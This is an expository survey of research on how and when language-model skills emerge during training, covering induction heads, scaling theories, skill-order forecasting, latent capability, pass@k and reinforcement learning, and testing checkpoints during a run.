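Baherwani and colleagues examined the moment when ordinary language models acquired a skill. Their test, completing a repeated string of numbers, produced the sudden rise in probability described in the previous section. They used Pythia models of five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run had 154 checkpoints. They counted a skill as learned if the model gave the correct token the highest probability at the end of training, and then searched for the earliest checkpoint at which it did so.

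Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the string, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though models of the same size could learn it at very different points in training.

The researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much each position draws on every earlier position. Then they copied the later checkpoint's patterns into the earlier one, one head at a time, without changing the earlier model's weights, and measured how much each copy raised the probability of the right answer. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together was enough to bring out the skill in the earlier checkpoint.

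*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reports that two heads accounted for most of the gain on the repeated string. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model needed to copy, the same division of labor that Olsson's team had found.

Baherwani's team found similar jumps on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something. In the last task, for example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One of the relevant heads attended strongly to "John" before a model learned this task, and mostly to "Mary" afterwards.

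The earlier checkpoints therefore already had most of what these tasks require. Once attention pointed to the right token, the rest of the network could turn that into the right answer. But the choice of tasks favors this result. Baherwani's team says that in the tasks it studied, the work left after finding the right pattern is relatively trivial. In the copying task, for example, the answer is already in the prompt, and the transplanted pattern points to it. A skill that requires a long calculation or a fact missing from the prompt might depend much less on where the model attends.

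A model could learn to complete one string at one checkpoint and a different string at another, so even copying is not quite a single skill learned at a single moment. The sets of influential heads for two strings overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but they were far from identical.

### Learning as a search for the right pattern

Nobody knows in advance which attention patterns a model needs for ordinary text, so Baherwani's team built an artificial task, which they call a linear map, where the right pattern is known. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the fifth output depends on inputs 2, 9 and 14, and those are 1, 0 and 1, that output is 0. These dependencies stay the same throughout training, and the model has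 to discover them.

A one-layer transformer learned this task in steps. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned another output bit. During the drop the researchers examined most closely, two of the eight heads went from spreading their attention widely to focusing on the correct inputs. The order in which the model learned the outputs varied with the random seed.

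The researchers then added a bias that pushed attention toward the right inputs from the start. The flat stretches disappeared, and the model solved the task almost immediately. Without the bias, it had spent nearly all its time finding the right inputs and little working out the answer from them.

The task seems to get harder as the number of possible patterns grows. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight. When each output depended on eight inputs, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the attention bias it learned the task in under 1,000. When each output depended on all 16 inputs, only one pattern was possible, and the task was easy again. Baherwani's team concludes that the model is in effect searching among the possible patterns.

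Longer inputs also make the search harder. In a second artificial task, each output depended on three neighboring cells in a row of cells. Although this pattern is simple, lengthening the row from 4 cells to 256 made the flat stretch much longer, and at 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With a bias toward the relevant cells, the flat stretch lasted about 100 steps regardless of the row's length.

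If learning is a search, larger models may learn faster because they have more attention heads, each of which could find the right pattern. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares the heads to lottery tickets. On the linear map task, many small heads did better than a few large ones with the same total width. But adding layers made this task harder to learn, and on the second task very small heads slowed learning. The larger Pythia models differ from the smaller ones in more than the number of heads, so their results don't show which difference made them learn faster.

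### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the overall loss falls smoothly, even if models learn skills in jumps, because it averages over a huge number of small jumps. In this theory, a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which the network has either learned or not. A few are useful all the time, but most are useful only rarely, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

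Suppose, for example, that skills are ranked from most to least common, and that the share of tokens that need skill number $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. Then 61% of tokens need the first skill, 15% need the second and 0.6% need the tenth. Suppose also that each token needs only one skill, that lacking it adds 1 to the loss on that token, and that a skill takes twice as long to learn if it comes up half as often.

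| Skills learned | Training time (first skill = 1) | Avoidable loss that remains | Drop in average loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.058 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0060 | 0.000061 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00061 | 0.00000061 |

The network still learns each skill in a single jump, which lowers the loss on the tokens that need it by 1. But the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00006, too little to see on the curve. From the second row on, learning ten times as many skills removes about nine-tenths of the remaining avoidable loss, so the avoidable loss follows a power law in the number of skills learned. More generally, if the share of tokens that need skill $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the avoidable loss remaining after $n$ skills is approximately proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

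The example uses $\alpha = 1$, but the exponent is much smaller for real models. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with model size in Pythia and found an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. In the theory, such a low exponent means that rare skills account for much more of the loss than in the example, and that learning ten times as many skills removes only about 17% of the remaining loss.

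They also built a dataset that fits the theory exactly, with 500 puzzles much like the outputs in Baherwani's linear map task. The puzzles ranged from common to rare, following a power law. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the total loss fell smoothly. In Baherwani's task, all 16 outputs count equally toward the loss, so every jump is large enough to see. Induction heads leave a visible bump for a similar reason. Text is full of repetition, so they help with many tokens.

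The evidence is weaker for real language models. When Michaud's team compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens fell sharply at one size, while the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but the researchers concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance.

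They tried to find the separate skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that produced similar gradients. One group, for example, consisted of tokens that continue a number sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but too imprecise to be a strong test of it.

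*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory can accurately predict how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the time to reach the $n$th skill is proportional to $n$, however rare the skill is.

Baherwani's team says its results support Michaud's theory because the models learned individual skills suddenly. But in that theory, how often a skill is useful determines when a network learns it, and Pythia models of the same size learned the same skill at different times or not at all. Michaud's team suggests forecasting a future skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Because the Pythia runs varied so much, such a forecast could at best give the odds that a particular run will learn the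 skill by a certain point.

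## The order in which skills appear and whether it can be forecast

Before a training run, a developer could try to forecast the model's final loss, the order in which it will acquire skills, and when a particular skill will appear in that run. These are separate problems, because the loss can fall along a predictable curve while individual skills appear early, late or not at all.

### The final loss

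OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, from much smaller training runs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe such forecasts as routine and write that they also help companies notice early when a run is going wrong.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion weights and uses them to predict the loss of 24 larger models. The average error was 1.3% with a power law and 0.8% with a more flexible curve. The larger models already existed, so this tested the method but was not a true forecast. An error of 1% is bigger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute.

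The accuracy of a forecast depends a good deal on the choice of curve. In another test, on models with up to 12 billion weights, a power law with no floor for the unpredictable part of text underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50. Adding the floor cut the average error from 22% to 6% for one set of models and from 22% to 10% for another.

The training settings matter too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) accounts for batch size, which the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues leaves out, and reports better predictions than theirs. Trial runs can also be too small. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models.

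### A shared order of learning

The simplest regularity is that language models learn to use more context as they train. A model that can't yet use context does best by guessing common words such as "the". Trott describes a study that compared the predictions of models with about 124 million weights with simple counts of words and word sequences. Around training step 1,000, the predictions most resembled the frequencies of single words. They then came closest to counts of two-word sequences, followed by three, four and five words. Other researchers have seen the same progression in models of different sizes trained on different text.

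Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a similar order among skills. They wrote 91 small tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", capitalize a letter, or translate "hola" into "hello". A composite task chains simple ones together, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING", or "hola" is translated and then reversed to give "olleh". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models, which came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion weights, and recorded when each model first got 80% of a task's questions right.

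Every model learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changing between capitals and small letters came next, then changing word forms, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came near the end. Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both acquired the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over all 45 pairs, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. As a rough guide, 0.81 means that if one model learned task A before task B, there is about a four-in-five chance that the other did too.

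The training data affected the order less than one might expect. Two models with 7 billion weights each, Amber, trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on data weighted toward code, acquired skills in orders that had a correlation of 0.87.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. One possible reason is that some composites have shortcuts. For example, a model can give the first letter of the English translation of "hola" without translating it, because "hola" and "hello" start with the same letter.

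The agreement between models depends on how one defines when a skill appears. When Liu and colleagues dated each task to the point where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. They point out that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. Models therefore seem to become competent at tasks in a similar order, even though they do not start improving in a similar order.

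Two features of the method may also make the order look more uniform than it is. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so some of the agreement between models is about which tasks are too hard. They also scored every task by exact match, which by itself makes tasks with longer answers appear later.

They then predicted the learning curves of composite tasks without using the scores on those tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state over prompts it answered correctly, which gave a list of numbers describing how the model does the task. They estimated each composite task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar lists. On average, the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. They were almost exact for translating French into English capitals but much worse for translating English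 into French capitals.

This method fills in a missing curve but does not forecast a future one, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly and the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoints. A known order could still be useful during a training run. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a new model is developing skills earlier or later than expected.

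### Following features across checkpoints

Test scores show the order in which skills become visible. To see what forms inside the model beforehand, researchers look for features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to recognizable patterns, such as plural nouns. A standard tool finds the features of one checkpoint by representing each activation as a combination of a few of them. But when researchers apply it to each checkpoint separately, the resulting lists of features do not match up, so researchers cannot tell whether a feature at step 5,000 is the same as one at step 50,000.

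A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints together. For a token $x$, it approximates the activations at checkpoint $\theta$ as

$$a^{\theta}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is on that token, which is the same for every checkpoint. The vector $d_i^{\theta}$ is what the feature contributes at that checkpoint, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. The training objective favors accurate approximations and penalizes active features in proportion to the length of $d_i^{\theta}$. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, the penalty shrinks that vector almost to zero. Plotting the vector's length against training time therefore shows when the feature forms and whether it lasts.

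Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They report two phases. In the first, statistical learning, the loss fell quickly but few new features formed. The models were mainly learning how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs, and their loss came close to the lowest value that these frequencies allow. The second phase, feature learning, began around step 1,000 of 143,000. Most features started to form then, and most lasted for the rest of training.

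More complex features tended to reach full strength later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength. They account for only about a tenth of the variation in timing, which is too little to predict when a particular feature will peak.

They also connected features to subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not the nearer noun, "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the skill.

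In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied the same kind of agreement in three models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb at different checkpoints. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50%, or chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. It then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing. Early features responded to particular fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to whole classes, such as plural nouns for people or nouns formed from verbs.

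In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language later merged into shared ones, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features than the European languages did. A model can therefore reorganize a good deal while its test score stays flat. Bayazit and colleagues caution that people had to judge what each feature meant, and that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. A search for interpretable features may therefore miss part of what models learn in their first phase.

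### When one skill will arrive

Most attempts to forecast the moment when a skill appears concern induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives an equation for the number of training tokens $N$ at which they start to form:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$B$ is the number of passages in a batch, $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens, and $T$ is a constant of about 570,000. If the batch size doubles, the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, since each step uses twice as many. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. A developer can calculate when the heads will form before training starts, but the prediction is the same for every run with the same settings.

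Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction heads would form in each training run. An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used that earlier head as an early sign. Each head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the right token. In Pythia, after 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token head already scored 0.37, while the best induction head scored 0.019. One stage later, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction head scored 0.93.

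The skill did not always last. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

Public checkpoints cannot show whether the warning sign predicts differences between runs, because all five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined had the same batch size and passage length, and all made the jump at the same point. Howe therefore trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. They learned to continue repeated patterns at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to reach the skill, and it ranked the runs almost perfectly from earliest to latest. A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

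A useful alarm must also not go off when the skill will not appear. Howe trained 15 models that could not acquire the skill, because their data had no repetition or they had only one layer, and there were no false alarms. He then designed a second language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. There, the warning head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, causing a false alarm in each. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in the model's predictions.

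Howe fixed his rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The skill arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a new language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the skill. A proportional rule worked better across 80 runs, in which the skill arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared. For example, a warning at step 5,000 would put the skill at about step 5,950. The proportional rule also held in all five runs of a further test.

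These results come from one author's work on one skill in very small models, and Howe writes that their use on frontier models has not been established. For most dangerous skills, nobody knows of an internal warning sign. A leading company trains its largest model only once, so it has no similar runs, some with the skill and some without, on which to calibrate an alarm.

Howe's results also seem to conflict with those of Baherwani and colleagues, who found that Pythia models of the same size learned to complete a repeated string at very different times or not at all. But Baherwani and colleagues tested the answer to a single prompt, while Howe tracked a general mechanism over many random sequences. The step at which a mechanism seems to appear can also depend on how it is measured. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model mostly appeared between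 steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after the jump Howe saw in smaller Pythia models at around step 1,000.

### Skills that come and go

Forecasting when a skill will appear is less useful if the skill can later disappear. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training* that skills can disappear throughout pretraining when a prompt allows both a shallow strategy and a more general one.

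In one test by Wen and colleagues, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to count upwards: 8 − 7 is 1, 1 + 1 is 2, 192 − 189 is 3. The model must then solve 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the count and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model got 81% of these questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call this "mode-hopping".

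Similar swings appeared on several other tests. One swapped the labels on positive and negative film reviews in the prompt to see whether the model would follow the examples or its usual associations. Others used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Another listed about 90 biographical facts about a historical figure without giving the name. The model consistently named the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who the person's doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

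Ordinary noise does not seem to explain the swings. The same model's scores on ten common datasets were stable. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. A single further training step barely changed the model's behavior, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one dominates. The smaller Olmo 3 model switched less on some tests only because it kept using the shallow strategy.

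A model that answers 4 may still know how to subtract. The test deliberately makes two strategies conflict, and the hopping shows which one prevails. The hopping is therefore compatible with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found, since their tasks mostly have no such conflict. When they counted a task as learned only after three checkpoints in a row above the threshold, the average correlation was still 0.79.

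The swings can still matter after pretraining. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust (53% against 21%) to attacks that start the model's response with the first words of a harmful answer. The comparison covers only a few checkpoints from one run, but it suggests that neither the loss nor the usual benchmarks would have identified the better starting point.

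### What developers can forecast today

Developers of large models routinely forecast only the final loss, and this forecast is most reliable when the new run closely resembles the smaller runs it is based on. They can sometimes forecast benchmark scores too, and Biderman and colleagues cite the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3 as examples. Liu and colleagues found that skills appear in a fairly regular order for simple language tasks in models with up to 13 billion weights, but they studied runs that had already finished. The batch equation can be used to predict when induction heads appear in models with up to 7 billion weights, while Howe's warnings for individual runs have worked only in two-layer models. None of these studies forecasts when a large model will gain a skill such as breaking into a computer network.

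Biderman and colleagues think research has paid too little attention to the problem. Developers usually wait for a finished model to misbehave and then patch it, an approach Biderman and colleagues call "fix it in post". They would rather have researchers learn to predict a model's properties from its training setup, then to intervene while a run is going wrong, and eventually to design training that produces the properties they want, with each step harder than the one before.

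One objection to developing a science of training is that models keep improving without one. Biderman and colleagues reply that methods found by trial and error offer limited guidance at the next scale. Another objection is that safety cannot wait for such a science, and they agree that quick fixes are often necessary. They also warn that a curve can predict well without explaining anything. For example, Howe's fixed gap of 975 steps held in two tests with new settings but failed when the learning rate changed.

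"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" examines whether it is possible to predict which passages a large model will memorize. Partly trained checkpoints of the model were better predictors than smaller models that had finished training, so a run in progress contains information that small trial runs do not. But even the predictions from checkpoints were not good enough, and the problem remains open.

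## Latent capability and what tests during a training run can show

Developers cannot yet forecast most skills, so they have to test for them. A failed test can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer asks a model to break into a practice computer network, and the model fails every time. It may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a better prompt, some fine-tuning or the right tools to use it. It may also have refused because post-training taught it to decline such requests.

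A capability is latent if the model does not show it by default but elicitation, such as better prompting or light fine-tuning, brings it out. It is absent if no reasonable amount of elicitation works. A refusal is usually easy to spot, but it does not show whether the model could have done the task. Developers teach most refusals in post-training, so base models rarely refuse, which is one reason to test base models.

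Whether a capability counts as latent or absent depends on how much effort the tester allows for drawing it out. Enough fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it never had, so a skill that appears after a hundred training examples was more likely latent than one that takes a million.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that a model solves by issuing commands over many steps. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models score near zero on it because they cannot reliably write commands in the format the software expects. These scores hide large differences in the models' programming skill, which become visible only after post-training.

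Some latent skills appear after only a tiny change to the weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tested 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 500 million to 32 billion weights. In the larger models, many of the changes improved performance on one task, often while making other tasks worse. Trying random changes and keeping the best ones worked as a post-training method. A random change contains no information about the task, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

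### Success in at least one of many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries looks incapable if the tester asks only once. Researchers therefore use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p$ = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. In practice nobody knows $p$, so testers generate $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

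$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The relevant value of $k$ depends on the use. A patient asking for medical advice gets one answer, but an attacker who can automatically check whether an exploit worked can try hundreds of times and needs only one success.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Pass@k became central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. For mathematics and programming, this training usually relies on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On one of these tests, a base model with 32 billion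 weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version, with 128 attempts each.

In an invented example of how this can happen, the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 10. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 80% on 70 of the 90 problems but reduces it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved after reinforcement learning |
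|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 56 |
| 10 | 36 | 70 |
| 30 | 71 | 70 |
| 256 | 90 | 70 |

The base models were probably not just guessing. A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems for the base model, and for 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

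"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that its abilities remain bounded by those of the base model. Distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning. If the base model always limited reinforcement learning in this way, a developer could sample the base model many times to get an upper limit on the abilities it could have after reinforcement learning.

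Researchers at NVIDIA replied in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on a wide mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had.

Later work suggests that a total score can hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems, so its total could fall despite the new solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer can, because a rise in pass@1 can conceal these losses.

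Still, 256 failures do not prove that a skill is absent. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The chance of 256 straight failures falls below 5% only when the success rate is above roughly 1.2%. Evidence from inside the network has the same limitation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. The paper concludes that training built them from scratch, but a link too weak to measure could have existed before.

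*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. As with exact-match scoring, a long solution succeeds only if every step does. If a problem takes 15 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 2,100 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about once in five attempts, even though it has learned no new step.

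### Knowing the pieces without being able to combine them

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% success rate and eight answers per group, every answer fails in 92% of groups.

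Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what this means for skills that a model has only in pieces. The task used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem asked for two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised practice and then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights:

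| Practice before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving digits, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

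The model in the third row could do each operation perfectly but never combined them, and reinforcement learning did not help. After a hundred examples that combined the operations, the model succeeded a few times, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. In the last row, pass@1 rose more than pass@64, as Yue and colleagues would predict for a model that could already solve most of the problems.

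Two of Qu's results make it harder to rule out a skill by testing a base model. A Gemma model with a billion weights, trained on the two operations separately, failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved 48% of those problems at the first attempt. The training logs showed that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so training had a few correct answers to reinforce.

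The other result concerns testing a skill piece by piece. The model in the second row had practiced addition only inside longer problems. When Qu asked it to do addition alone, it failed every time, although it added correctly in some of its full solutions. A tester who checked each piece separately would have concluded that the model couldn't add.

These were small models and an artificial task, and nobody knows how often the same thing happens with skills such as chemistry or hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the wider debate unresolved but describes a growing view that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. That view seems right given Qu's results. Repeated sampling from a base model can show that a skill is present. Failure after many attempts makes it less likely that reinforcement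 learning will bring the skill out soon, but does not set a limit on what the model can eventually learn that way.

### How the stages affect one another

The stage before reinforcement learning can therefore determine what reinforcement learning achieves. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion weights to study the stages together, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Very long pretraining and very long post-training both brought diminishing returns. Continued pretraining on material from a particular field, which resembles mid-training, was crucial to prepare models for post-training, but it required steps to keep the models from forgetting what they had learned before.

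Reinforcement learning can also begin much earlier than it usually does. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested different kinds of post-training on each of several checkpoints saved while pretraining a model with a billion weights. According to Qu's summary, reinforcement learning improved reasoning substantially even at fairly early checkpoints. Applied directly, without fine-tuning first, it could raise both pass@1 and success over many attempts. The full paper shows that results at a very early checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, depended heavily on the random seed. A single failed attempt to train a skill into an early checkpoint is thus weak evidence that the checkpoint is not ready for it.

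### What developers can measure at each point

| Point in the run | What developers can measure | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and pilot runs | Planned compute and data, scores of small models | Anything from a tiny share of the main run to a large one | Skills that appear only with more training |
| Pretraining | Loss at every step, test scores at checkpoints | Little computation for short questions | Skills a base model cannot yet display |
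| Mid-training | The same, plus scores after a short fine-tuning | A small training run for each checkpoint | Skills that need long reinforcement learning |
| Post-training | Complete tasks with tools, attempts to get around refusals | Long agent runs and expert time | Changes made after the test |
| Internal use | Behavior in the company's own work | Staff time, and the risk of real accidents | Tasks that employees never try |
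| Release | Behavior with the public | Harm may come before the warning | Misuse that the developer cannot see |

Pilot runs vary widely in size. The developers of ZGCM-1, an open model with 7.4 billion weights, chose their data with the help of a model of 300 million weights trained on about 30 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, training this smaller model took about 0.03% of the compute of the main pretraining run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, describes two pilots that stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 11.8 trillion for the main run.

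After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The developers changed both the data and the training settings between runs, so the scores do not show which changes helped. They used the pilots to find faults and did not try to extrapolate the final scores. They argue that when a question involves the model's design, data and software together, a pilot large enough to answer it costs as much as the run itself.

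Pretraining computes the loss at every step, so the developer needs no separate test to get it. The loss is a good guide to whether the run is healthy, but a poor way to choose between closely matched recipes. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the order of several runs changed near the end of training, as the learning rate fell. In a comparison of three closely matched recipes, the one with the lowest final loss, 2.488, was not the best on any of the benchmarks.

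### Fifty-four checkpoints of one model

*ZGCM-1* (2026) gives the most detailed public example of testing during a training run. The team tested 54 checkpoints of the base model, without fine-tuning, using the same questions and settings each time. The first checkpoint came after 40 billion tokens and the last after 4.19 trillion. The table gives averages over five neighboring checkpoints, in percent.

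| Test | Start of the run | Around 1 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic (reworded school mathematics) | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 |

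All the scores rose, but at different times. Most of the gain on WinoGrande came by 1 trillion tokens and most of the gain on MMLU by 2.5 trillion, while programming scores were still improving steadily at the end. A developer who watched only MMLU would have thought the model had almost stopped learning.

Such tests take little computation. The team used subsets of the benchmarks, at most about 4,200 questions in all. If each question takes 1,000 tokens, testing all 54 checkpoints would need about $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the computation used in pretraining. Tests in which a model works for hours with tools, or in which experts try to misuse it, require far more resources.

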